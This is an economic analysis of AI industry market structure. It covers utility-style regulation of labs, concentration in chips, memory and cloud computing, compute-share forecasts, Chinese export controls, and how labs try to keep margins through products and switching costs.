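Narechania concluded that public regulation is usually better than competition where a natural monopoly exists. Governments regulated prices and service for railways, electric grids and telephone networks, and he would extend that approach to machine learning, partly to limit intrusive data collection and algorithmic discrimination. *Key Legal Insights from Professor Tejas Narechania* also allows for a natural oligopoly, in which rising costs leave a few companies instead of one. The 2023 draft of *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* adds industrial policy, public AI services and cooperative governance to the remedies.

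Under utility-style regulation, the government lets one firm serve the market and sets a price that covers its costs. The entry example shows the attraction of this when training costs $400:

| Arrangement | Total spent on training | Price per unit | Units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four competing labs | $1,600 | $30 | 80 |
| One unregulated lab | $400 | $60 | 50 |
| One lab, price set to cover its costs | $400 | $14.17 | 96 |

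The regulated lab sells at less than half the price that four competitors would charge, because its customers pay for one training run instead of four. This is the best argument for regulating AI like an electricity network, but such regulation requires the regulator to know the lab's costs.

The comparison also assumes that one regulated lab would build models as good as those of several competing labs. Goldstein and Salib argue that it wouldn't, because even leading experts disagree about how to improve AI, and the only way to find out is to let several companies make large bets, most of which will fail. A regulator would have to choose one direction for everybody. In the example, the customers of four competing labs would be as well off as those of the regulated lab if competition made each unit worth about $20 more to them. Prices for a given level of capability have recently fallen by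 tens of per cent a year, so competition could plausibly make up that difference within a year or two.

For the same reason, Goldstein and Salib think moderate market power could be good for innovation. They cite the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize, for the idea that innovation is highest when firms face enough competition to push them but can still profit from success. (That finding comes from a 2005 paper that Aghion and Howitt wrote with three colleagues. In their original 1992 model, market power simply encourages innovation.) A few frontier labs, with followers close behind, may be near this optimum. Goldstein and Salib advise doing nothing for now, even if AI turns out to be a natural monopoly.

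They are equally doubtful about the other remedies. Private investors already invest heavily in AI, and Meta reportedly offered engineers packages of $100 million, so a state-funded competitor would have to match those sums or would mostly displace private spending. They would support a public lab with a goal that companies wouldn't pursue. They see little point in sharing profits with users while the labs spend everything on research, and think taxes could spread the gains later.

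Regulation can also stay in force after it has stopped being useful. Lorries began taking freight from American railways in the 1920s, but Congress didn't lift most controls on railway rates until 1980. A rule that set token prices in 2026 would have needed rewriting several times that year.

Narechania warned that waiting to regulate would leave existing harms unaddressed and let a future monopolist grow strong enough to resist regulation. Some of those harms, such as misuse of personal data, don't depend on how many labs there are, and ordinary privacy or discrimination law could address them now. His concern about political power is harder to address, because a lab with several hundred billion dollars of computing commitments would fight hard against a price cap.

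Price regulation makes more sense if training budgets level off, as Amodei expects, and models stop improving quickly. Duplicate training runs would then produce much less progress, and costs would no longer change every few months, so a regulator could estimate them. Regulators could prepare by collecting data on each lab's training and serving costs now. In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission similarly demanded information about the partnerships that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had made with OpenAI and Anthropic.

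## Who owns the chips and data centres

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware that runs their models, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. The price of a token therefore depends on competition among chipmakers and cloud companies as well as among the labs.

The OECD's July 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports lively competition between models. The number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the price of a model of a given quality fell by nearly 80%. The OECD is much more worried about chips and cloud computing, where fixed costs are high, development takes years and the first companies to grow large have kept their lead. It doesn't conclude that concentration has already harmed customers in those markets.

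### From lithography to the cloud

One company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the patterns of leading AI chips on silicon. TSMC uses these machines to make chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design. It mounts each processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which three other companies make. Cloud companies then put the finished chips in data centres.

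| Stage | Main sellers | Position | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | Only maker | 53% gross |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC | Nearly all leading AI chips | 60% gross |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Most of the supply | 49% operating (SK Hynix) |
| AI chips | Nvidia | Over 66% of computing capacity in use | About 75% gross |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% of AI computing | 35% operating (Amazon's cloud) |

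The shares are for the end of 2025 and come from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) and its count of who owns the chips. The margins come from the companies' accounts for 2025, except Nvidia's, which is for the quarter to January 2026. The two operating margins would be higher if measured as gross margins.

The OECD puts Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processors at 90%, but that is a 2023 figure and leaves out the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, more than any other company, mostly because of its own chips, called TPUs.

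Matsuoka (2026) reports in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* that contract prices for ordinary memory chips rose about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. Memory now makes up 40% to 50% of the cost of an AI chip's parts. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the four largest chip designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, but only about 12% of its most advanced processors. The shortage that year was therefore mainly in memory and packaging.

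### Markups on markups

At Nvidia's gross margin of 75%, a $40,000 chip costs the company about $10,000. If its suppliers keep 60% of that as gross margin, as TSMC does, they spend about $4,000 making the chip. The other $36,000 is gross margin for Nvidia and its suppliers, though part of it pays for designing the chip, much as part of a lab's margin pays for training. A host that sells tokens at cost still passes all of this margin on to its customers.

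Monopolies at successive stages of a supply chain can push the price higher than a single monopoly would. A lab treats the price of chips as its cost and adds its own markup, ignoring the sales the chipmaker loses as a result. Economists call this double marginalisation. The table uses the entry example's demand (*P* = $110 − *Q*), a production cost of $10 a unit and no fixed costs.

| Arrangement | Units sold | Price to the customer | Profit of the whole chain |
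|---|---|---|---|
| Competition at every stage | 100 | $10.00 | $0 |
| Monopoly chipmaker, competing labs | 50 | $60.00 | $2,500 |
| Monopoly chipmaker, monopoly lab | 25 | $85.00 | $1,875 |
| Monopoly memory maker, chipmaker and lab | 12.5 | $97.50 | $1,094 |

In the second row, competition has reduced the labs' margin to zero, but customers still pay six times what inference costs to produce. Inference can therefore be a commodity for the companies that sell it even when its price is far above the cost of production.

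If the chipmaker and the lab in the third row merged, the price would fall from $85 to $60 and their joint profit would rise. Google, which spans most of the chain, comes closest to this. But an integrated company can favour its own products. The OECD warns of bundling, preferential pricing and refusals to supply, and Google sells computing to Anthropic while competing with it. In practice, separate companies can also avoid some of the double markup by negotiating price and quantity together in long contracts.

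The largest markup moves to whichever stage is short of capacity. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, described these shifts in an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*. In 2023 memory makers earned almost nothing from AI. About a year before the interview, the labs were selling tokens for less than they spent on computing, and the hardware companies made the profit. By August 2026 the labs' margins had jumped, and memory makers were earning much more than TSMC, which raises its prices slowly.

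### What large buyers save

The OECD lists economies of scale in chips, cloud computing and models but does not measure them. The best measurements are of custom chips. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e offers more computation per dollar than any other chip, and Nvidia's high margin makes its chips worse value than some custom designs. Designing a chip is a fixed cost, so it is worthwhile only for companies that need a great many. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

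A newcomer would find it hard to succeed with its own chips. Matsuoka, a computer scientist at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, estimates that a company putting its own chips into its first data centre has a 25% chance of success and a 41% chance of losing money. He based these percentages on scenarios, not past attempts. Designing its own chips would let the company avoid paying Nvidia's margin, but it would still pay the high price of memory.

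Large companies also borrow more easily. Dylan Patel explained that an ordinary cloud company has to sign up a customer before lenders will fund its data centre, while Meta and SpaceX can build first and then sell the finished capacity to whoever will pay most. Meta has recently borrowed at 5% to 6%. If a smaller company paid 12%, its yearly payments on a chip financed over five years would be about 17% higher than at 6%. Even the largest companies are running short of their own cash. In June Epoch AI projected that the five biggest cloud companies would spend more on construction and equipment in the third quarter than their operations brought in.

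There is less evidence that large orders make computing cheaper. Google is reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia chips, or about $11 an hour each, roughly twice the open-market price. Large buyers pay extra for security and for getting so many chips in one place quickly. Deals signed years ahead may well include discounts, but their terms are private. The claim that large companies get cheaper electricity is also mostly unsupported. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but companies want big sites partly to train larger models, so this isn't evidence that they get cheaper electricity.

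Matsuoka thinks the most durable advantage is having bought chips earlier. Reading from memory limits how fast a chip writes tokens, so he measures cost per petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data moved. A new Nvidia GB300 costs 17.4 cents per petabyte, including its purchase price. An H100 whose purchase price has been written off costs 5.4 cents, less than a third as much. In a price war, the H100's owner could charge 10 cents and make a profit while the GB300's owner lost money. The cost gap between new and written-off chips shrinks to about 1.9 times in 2027, then widens again as today's chips are paid off.

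This advantage doesn't matter while chips are scarce. On Matsuoka's assumptions an H100 moves about 6 petabytes an hour, so July's rent of $2.74 an hour works out to about 45 cents a petabyte. A newcomer with new chips could undercut that price and still earn a large margin. The old chips would keep out competitors only if rents fell by more than half.

### Will two labs use most of the world's computing?

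Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Even with xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta, the total was probably under half. The rest went to recommendation systems, cloud customers, smaller labs and open models.

Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to control most of the world's usable computing capacity, measured by the electrical power it needs, by the end of 2028. OpenAI began 2026 with 2 gigawatts and Anthropic with slightly less, and he expects each to end the year above 5. He forecasts global capacity to grow by about 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028. He expects the two labs to take about 30% of the new capacity in 2026 and 40% to 50% in 2027, and estimates that they would need 70% to 80% in 2028 to approach a combined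 100 gigawatts.

His total of just over 200 gigawatts in 2028 implies that the world started 2026 with about 50. The table uses the midpoint of each range. The last column assumes that each year's chips do 40% more work per watt than the previous year's, and that the older stock is on average 60% as efficient as the 2026 chips.

| End of year | World, gigawatts | Two labs, gigawatts | Labs' share of power | Labs' share of computing |
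|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 80 | 13 | 16% | 19% |
| 2027 | 130 | 35.5 | 27% | 33% |
| 2028 | 200 | 88 | 44% | 55% |

The forecast is only narrowly met on these numbers, and the result depends almost entirely on the labs' share of new capacity in 2028. If they took 45% that year, as in 2027, they would finish with about 39% of the world's computing. Starting from Epoch AI's higher estimate for 2025 adds only about one percentage point.

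In Epoch AI's own, slower illustration, the two labs start with a 20% share and quadruple their computing every year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. This is a reasonable guide to the pace, since Epoch AI reported in November that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

Dylan Patel doubted that the labs could take 70% to 80% of new capacity at near current prices. Renting a megawatt of computing for a year usually costs $10 million to $15 million, or about $1.60 to $2.50 an hour for the 1.44-kilowatt chip in the earlier cost example. Anyone can rent computing at that price, download an open model such as Kimi and make money selling tokens on OpenRouter. To outbid these hosts, the labs might have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt a year, or about $4 to $8 an hour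 for the same chip. He also thought that Google, Meta and Amazon might refuse to sell so much, and that safety rules could keep the labs' best models off the market and cut the revenue that pays for the chips.

A lab can use most of the computing without owning it, and his figures count rented chips, including those Amazon uses to run Anthropic's models for Amazon's customers. While chips are scarce, their owners can take much of what the labs earn, as SpaceX has done. In a glut, a lab that rented half of the world's chips would have the kind of power Rockefeller had over the railways, because no cloud company could easily replace it as a customer.

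### The argument that computing must get dearer

Dwarkesh Patel (no relation to Dylan) made the case for expecting higher prices in an August essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, which he hosts. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, while the labs' computing grew threefold. If that continued, each unit of computing would have to earn 3.3 times as much each year as the year before. The labs could use more of their chips for inference and fewer for research, but they don't want to. Patel concluded that either their margins would rise or computing would cost more.

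A lab with an 80% margin on inference, which he thinks Anthropic has on its best model, spends 20 cents on computing for every dollar of sales. If a unit of computing brings in 3.3 times as much next year and costs the same, that spending will fall to 6 cents and the margin will rise to 94%. He finds that implausible, because rivals would undercut the lab. For the margin to stay at 80%, the price of computing would have to rise 3.3-fold.

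He doesn't think supply can grow much faster. The threefold growth combines better chips (1.4 times a year), new factories (1.2 times) and AI's growing share of the most advanced silicon (1.8 times). AI's share of TSMC's newest large-scale process was about 60% and would reach 86% by the end of 2027. After that, little capacity would remain to shift from phones and computers to AI, and supply would grow about 1.7-fold a year.

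He also thinks expensive chips would help the labs with the best models. Suppose a weak model and a strong one each need an hour of chip time for a job, and their owners charge $1 and $3 on top of the chip cost. If the chip costs $2 an hour, the strong model costs $5 and the weak one $3, a difference of 67%. If the chip costs $20 an hour, they cost $23 and $21, a difference of 10%, so more customers will choose the strong model. The strong model gains further if it can finish the job in less chip time.

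The argument's weakest point is revenue growth. Anthropic's sales rose 47% in the third quarter, a rate that would multiply them 4.7-fold if it held for a year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power, largely because newer chips suit the work better. On those figures, revenue is growing barely faster than capacity. The argument would regain strength if Anthropic's growth sped up again, but it would still depend on projecting both trends forward.

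Dwarkesh Patel also calculates that if an H100 could do a human software engineer's job, it should rent for over $250,000 a year, 15 times its open-market price. A reader of the essay objected that this is the value of the work, not the price of the chip. If several labs could offer the same engineer, competition would push the price down towards that of the next-best alternative, and customers would keep much of the difference. The markup table shows how this split varies with each arrangement. The high value of the work would lead to high chip rents only if chips stayed scarce.

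### How long a shortage can last

The investor David Cahn took the opposite view in 2024, in a passage on Simon Willison's Weblog that contrasted data centres with railways. A company that owns the tracks between two cities can charge what it likes because there is room for only so many lines, but anyone can build another data centre. Many new companies were entering the business, and he thought rented computing was becoming a commodity sold by the hour.

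Rents fell for the next year and a half, as Cahn predicted, and then rose. By August 2026 rents on the open market were more than 40% above their February low, according to Dwarkesh Patel's essay. The rent of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips reached $4.08 an hour in April, up 48% in 60 days, according to *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (Tunguz, 2026). MBI Deep Dives reported that Nebius, one of the new cloud companies, told investors it now decides when to sell, to whom and on what terms. Cahn was right that an hour on one H100 is much like an hour on another, but his conclusion about price also depends on sellers having spare chips, and in 2026 they had none. Despite the newcomers, the five biggest cloud companies' share of AI computing rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

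In the interview, Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Dylan Patel that high prices should eventually attract more supply. He estimated that $6 billion spent on chip factories buys enough capacity to produce a gigawatt of AI chips every year, and that each gigawatt earns about $100 billion a year. Over five years, the chips from that investment would bring in $1.5 trillion, so even after everyone else in the supply chain has been paid, somebody should be rushing to build more factories.

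Dylan Patel agreed about the incentive but expected a long delay. Chip factories need ASML's machines, which need mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss, and each supplier waits for firm orders before it expands. He expected ASML to make about 100 EUV machines in 2030, which he thought was too few. Chip supply takes several years to respond to high prices, compared with a few months for shale drillers, so a temporary shortage can last for most of a decade.

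Forecasts differ on when the shortage will end. Matsuoka expects new memory factories to make a difference in 2027 and 2028, but notes that SK Hynix has warned the shortage could last until 2030. Bank of America expects demand to exceed supply through 2029. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, compared with sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, though they could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

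A glut could follow. Matsuoka calculates that if companies build everything they have announced and memory traffic per token falls 30% a year, token use must roughly double every year for four years for the new data centres to pay off. If memory traffic per token falls only 15% a year, annual growth of about 60% is enough, because the same number of tokens needs more chips. He gives a 25% chance to a crash in which tokens become a commodity, and the same chance to an oligopoly in which the owners of older chips undercut everyone else.

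### China

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the leading American cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. American export controls keep them from buying the best chips and from having TSMC make the ones they design. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's AI computing power.

Huawei is China's main domestic source of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so together they would provide less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. High-bandwidth memory is the main obstacle, and if Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and a related report, Huawei's data centre at Horinger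 in Inner Mongolia cost an estimated $6.4 billion and has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's Ascend 950DT will sell for about $20,000, half the price of Nvidia's B300. Its memory bandwidth is also half the B300's, so the two chips would cost the same per unit of bandwidth, the characteristic that matters most for generating tokens. Nvidia would still have an advantage in practice because its software is better. China's main difficulty is therefore the number of chips it can make.

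Dylan Patel expects China to have 30 gigawatts or less in 2028 but thinks it could add 50 in 2029, the equivalent of perhaps 20 gigawatts of American chips. The Council on Foreign Relations is more doubtful about Huawei. It calculates that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave the company with less than half of Nvidia's output, and that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

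Chinese labs have done well with little computing capacity. Dylan Patel estimates that the leading ones, apart from ByteDance, have 100 to 200 megawatts each, compared with Anthropic's 5 gigawatts. He explains that even Anthropic used less than 200 megawatts at a time to train Mythos, one of its strongest models, and used far more for experiments, many of which a follower can skip.

Chinese labs also rent Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business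 Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

The rule could affect token prices outside China in two ways. Chips that Chinese labs can no longer rent would become available to other customers, which should lower rents slightly. The larger effect would come later, if new Chinese models arrived half as often. American and European hosts could keep selling the models already released, but the quality gap with closed models would widen and the closed labs could charge more.

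## AI labs that sell finished products instead of tokens

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so other companies earn the large markups on hardware. Narayanan and Kapur expect the labs to look for profit instead in applications and AI agents that customers find hard to leave.

### Does inference meet the conditions for a price war?

The price war they predict for plain inference depends on five conditions: similar models, similar costs, no local markets, no collusion and easy switching.

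The leading models score close together on benchmarks, but customers behave as if the differences matter. Azhar (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Some of that is automatic, because customers often accept a new version at the old price. But Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly on factors that benchmarks mostly don't measure: several versions of Claude Opus that users disliked, the terms under which its Fable model retains data, and the quality of OpenAI's Astra.

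The labs' costs are less similar than the argument requires. Google runs its models on chips it designs itself, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly pay another company's markup on their chips. If one water seller on the beach pays 40 cents a bottle and the other pays 50, the price stops falling just below 50 cents, and the seller with lower costs keeps almost 10 cents a bottle. In a price war, Google could therefore keep a margin after its rivals had lost theirs.

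Narayanan and Kapur are mostly right that inference has no local monopolies, although some European buyers need to keep their data in Europe and so have fewer sellers to choose from. The chip shortage, which Narayanan and Kapur expect to pass, does more to keep prices high.

They also consider collusion unlikely. A few firms that can see one another's prices can keep them high without an agreement, but the price cuts of summer 2026 suggest that the labs weren't doing so.

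The evidence is strongest for easy switching by customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that business customers who pay by use brought in $13.1 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80% of Anthropic's revenue. Many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic now offers lower token prices to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years. *Anthropic未履行合同金额138亿美元，预计未来12个月确认75%* (钛媒体, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of September, about three-quarters of it due within a year. The part due within a year is only about 15% of what Anthropic would earn in that time at its third-quarter rate.

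Even so, the price of inference is still well above marginal cost. Kahn reports that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, on revenue of $16.3 billion, a gross margin of 85%. Qiu's *The Year the Commodity Layer Ate the Stack* cites a lower estimate by SemiAnalysis, in which Anthropic's margin on inference rose from 38% to more than 70% in about six months. Even at 70%, customers pay over three times what it costs to serve them. Qiu concludes that the popular forecast of cheap models and profitable applications has failed. Narayanan and Kapur would answer that 2026 is a transition, much as American railways earned about 15% a year on their capital until 1860 and went bankrupt in large numbers once capacity had caught up with demand. Nobody can test their forecast properly until chips are plentiful.

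### Reworking the $16–32 trillion

Narayanan and Kapur get their figure of $16–32 trillion in annual revenue by spreading the $4–8 trillion investment over five years, which gives $0.8–1.6 trillion a year, and dividing that by a 5% net margin.

The calculation counts the cost of the data centres twice. Net margin is what remains after all costs, including depreciation of the equipment or the rent that covers it. According to Tully, Anthropic's adjusted operating profit was 10% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, after it had paid the cloud companies for computing. The cloud companies recover their investment from those payments, so Anthropic doesn't have to repay it out of its 10%.

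The correct divisor is the share of revenue that goes towards the infrastructure:

| Share of revenue that repays the infrastructure | Yearly revenue needed for $4 trillion | Yearly revenue needed for $8 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, as in the essay | $16 trillion | $32 trillion |
| 25% | $3.2 trillion | $6.4 trillion |
| 50% | $1.6 trillion | $3.2 trillion |

Anthropic spent 55% of its first-half revenue on computing and infrastructure. Some of that paid for electricity and the cloud companies' profits, so a share of 25% to 50% seems reasonable. If investors also wanted a 10% annual return, the figures would rise by about a third, to between $2 trillion and $8 trillion, or roughly 2% to 7% of world output.

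OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion a year at that rate, so their revenue would still have to grow between 20-fold and 80-fold to pay for the infrastructure. But they don't have to pay for all of it, since much of it serves Google's and Meta's own businesses. So thin margins alone don't make the investment hopeless, although the original calculation suggests they do.

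### How a product holds its customers

Enterprise software companies have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades because copying a program costs almost nothing, programs stay useful for years, and customers find it hard to leave. Narayanan and Kapur think the AI labs are trying to gain these advantages, especially the last.

Suppose a company's AI system stores its documents, instructions and past work, and rebuilding and testing all this with another supplier would cost $200,000. A rival offers an equally good system for $50,000 a month. If the company plans a year ahead, its present supplier can charge up to $66,667 a month, a third more than the rival, before switching saves money. If the company bought only tokens and could switch for $2,000, the supplier could charge at most $167 a month more than the rival.

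The supplier doesn't keep all of that premium, because labs that expect to earn it later will compete for new customers with discounts, free credits and engineers who help set up the system. The economist Paul Klemperer showed in the 1980s that such early bargains can use up much of the later gain.

Stored data and memory are the most promising source of switching costs. An AI system that a company has used for two years may hold conversation histories, searchable documents, custom instructions and the tests the company uses to check the system's work. Narayanan and Kapur think the switching costs would be strongest for agents that work as members of a team, such as Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. Such an agent would pick up knowledge that nobody had written down, and could become "a digital employee that effectively cannot be fired". It would also let a lab compete for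 companies' wage bills, which are far larger than their software budgets.

The labs are a long way from that. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude Enterprise users who don't write code bring in less than $75 a month each on average. That is about 1% of the pay of someone who earns $6,000 a month. Most company records also sit in older systems the labs don't control, such as Salesforce and SAP.

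Developer ecosystems have done little for the labs so far. Windows became more valuable as more people wrote programs for it. OpenAI tried to create a similar effect with a store for customised versions of ChatGPT, but it failed. Narayanan and Kapur consider the market for Claude plugins too thin to keep users from leaving Claude.

Bundling favours Google and Microsoft over labs that don't sell office software. In January 2025 Google added its Gemini assistant to its Workspace office programs and raised the price of a standard business plan from $12 to $14 a month per user. A rival that sells an assistant separately for $20 has to persuade Workspace customers that it is worth $18 more than Gemini. Microsoft can add its Copilot assistant to a contract that a company is already renewing, although it launched the full business version in 2023 at an extra $30 a month. The revenue from either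 assistant is hard to estimate because part of the price is included in the subscription.

Habit can keep customers from leaving too. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in 2025, so many users protested that the company brought it back. Employees learn the quirks of one product and may forget how to work without it. Buyers of writing or advice often can't judge its quality even after using it, so they stay with a name they trust, as they do with lawyers.

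Charging for results would let a lab share in the value of the work. If a resolved customer complaint costs 10 cents in tokens and saves the customer $5 of staff time, the lab could charge $1. But a rival could charge 90 cents, so this works only if something else keeps the customer from leaving. Results are also hard to define. A fee per resolved complaint encourages customers to put several problems into one complaint and the lab to close complaints without solving them.

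### What ChatGPT and Claude Code have achieved

OpenAI has always been mainly a product company. Consumer products, led by ChatGPT, brought in about 60% of its revenue at the start of 2026 and businesses the other 40%, according to IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026). By August, business revenue had overtaken consumer revenue. In *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, Blake (2026) credits the growth partly to coding agents and to ChatGPT Work, an agent for companies, so the shift wasn't a return to selling plain tokens. Business revenue also includes tokens sold to developers, and the exact share from finished products isn't public.

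Anthropic depended more on developers who bought tokens for their own software until sales of its coding agent, Claude Code, grew quickly. By early 2026, Claude Code had annualised revenue of $2.5 billion. That was over a quarter of Anthropic's annualised sales in late 2025, but about an eighth of them in the first quarter of 2026. Companies often pay for Claude Code by the token, so much of its revenue is included in the 80% of Anthropic's revenue that comes from usage fees.

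PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) gives Claude Code 54% of the business market for AI coding. Its analysts argue that a benchmark lead fades in six to twelve months, while the cost of removing Claude Code from a company's systems for testing and releasing software does not. Later events count against this argument. In July OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, told staff that heavy users of Claude Code were getting large bills and looking for alternatives, according to 赵's *OpenAI年化收入提速，CFO内部喊话：7月一个月顶过整个二季度*. Taylor has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI's revenue then rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, while Anthropic's growth fell to about the same rate. If Claude Code had locked its customers in, OpenAI should have found it harder to catch up.

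Some of those customers probably use both. *Contested Ground* (2025) found that companies were buying from several AI providers at once, probably because they had learned from earlier software purchases to fear lock-in. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes analyst Harrison Rolfes, who says one of Anthropic's remaining hurdles is to become almost impossible to replace.

### Wells, refineries and filling stations

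Some writers compare labs that sell finished products to the largest oil companies, which own wells, refineries and filling stations. *AI Value Captured by the Token Refineries*, an article in the newsletter aiproem, uses a venture capitalist's version of the comparison, in which tokens are crude oil and customers pay for finished work such as a contract review or a processed insurance claim. Companies like Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, are independent refiners. OpenAI and Anthropic are producers that refine some of their own crude into ChatGPT and Claude. An AI company earns the difference between what its tokens cost and what its finished work sells for.

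Owning wells, refineries and fuel sales together only partly protected oil companies when crude became cheap. ExxonMobil earned $27.5 billion from its wells in 2014 and $3.0 billion from refining and selling fuel. In 2015, after the price of crude collapsed, it earned $7.1 billion from its wells and $6.6 billion from refining and selling fuel. Refining became more profitable because fuel prices had fallen less than the price of crude, but the gain offset only about a sixth of the drop in earnings from the wells.

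A lab with its own products would have similar protection if the price of tokens fell to cost. But independent application companies could buy the same cheap tokens, and if there were many of them, they would pass the saving on to customers and shrink the lab's margin as well. aiproem argues that this has already happened in China, where good open-weight models are widely available and application companies earn thin spreads. It expects spreads to last where few companies can enter the market, as in medicine or defence, or where a product holds years of a customer's records.

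The comparison is weak in several places. In 2014 ExxonMobil made nine times as much from its wells as from everything downstream, because good oilfields are scarce. The token-refinery theory predicts more profit downstream, so its best precedent is Standard Oil, which grew rich on refining and transport while crude was plentiful. A modern refinery also costs billions of dollars to build, whereas a few programmers can start an AI application. Drivers lose nothing by switching filling stations, so oil has no equivalent of customers' stored data. Each new AI model can also do some of the work that applications used to add, while crude oil still needs as much refining as before. aiproem notes that the benefits of clever prompting in particular are soon built into models.

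### Who else could keep the margin

Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect most of the value to go to the companies that put AI to use, because reorganising work is harder than buying a better model. In their example of a tax authority that wants to detect fraud, existing models can find suspicious returns, but officials still have to justify each decision in law and defend it on appeal. From 2009 the United States spent $27 billion moving hospital records onto computers, and more than a decade later doctors were spending about half their day filling them in.

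They also doubt that labs can learn enough from customers to pull ahead. The data that would improve a model for a particular industry is on the customers' servers, and contracts usually bar the labs from training on it. Narayanan and Kapur note that a lab would need only one willing customer in each industry to get started.

Narayanan and Kapur object that Garicano and Saa-Requejo treat the labs as selling only models. Labs now send engineers to customers and work with consulting firms such as PwC, so they are also trying to sell the reorganisation of their customers' work. This is slow and depends on people, and consultants and software companies have been doing it for longer.

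Open standards also make it harder for a lab to keep customers. In 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a shared way to connect models to outside data and tools, and other labs adopted it. A company that has connected its sales records this way can reuse much of that work if it switches to another lab's model. Narayanan and Kapur accept that if the software coordinating a company's agents stays this easy to replace, the value may go to the companies that install the agents and to their customers.

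They also accept that Microsoft could learn to sell AI before the labs learn to sell office software. aiproem contrasts the views of Evans and the technology analyst Ben Thompson. Thompson thinks owning products such as ChatGPT puts the labs in a better position than people expected, while Evans thinks established companies have matched the labs' technology and have better ways of reaching customers. The labs are strongest in coding, where they built popular tools early and programmers can quickly tell whether the output works. Elsewhere, established software companies have the advantage because they already hold their customers' records and contracts.

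### When the supplier is also a rival

A lab that sells both tokens and applications competes with some of its own customers. Singh's *the app layer is a trap* describes how Cursor, which makes a popular code editor, paid Anthropic and OpenAI for models while both marketed coding tools to Cursor's users. Suppose a coding session uses tokens that cost the lab $5 to produce and that it sells for $15, and every seller has other costs of $3 a session. The lab can sell its own sessions at $16 and make $8 on each, while a competitor that buys the tokens has to charge $18 to break even.

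American law offers little help to a company that competes with its own supplier. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a company with no duty to supply its rivals may squeeze them between a high wholesale price and a low retail price. European courts have treated the same squeeze as an abuse, but only by a dominant company, and no lab is clearly dominant. Cursor responded to this pressure by training its own coding model, Composer, on top of an open-weight one.

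A lab can also disadvantage rivals without changing its prices. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) describes three ways. The lab can answer competitors' requests more slowly or refuse more of them when its chips are busy. It can keep new features or longer context lengths for its own products. And when its agents choose which service to use, it can steer them towards its own. Outsiders can hardly see any of this, and the lab can attribute it to capacity or safety. A lab may not want to drive competitors out, since weak ones keep buying tokens without threatening its products.

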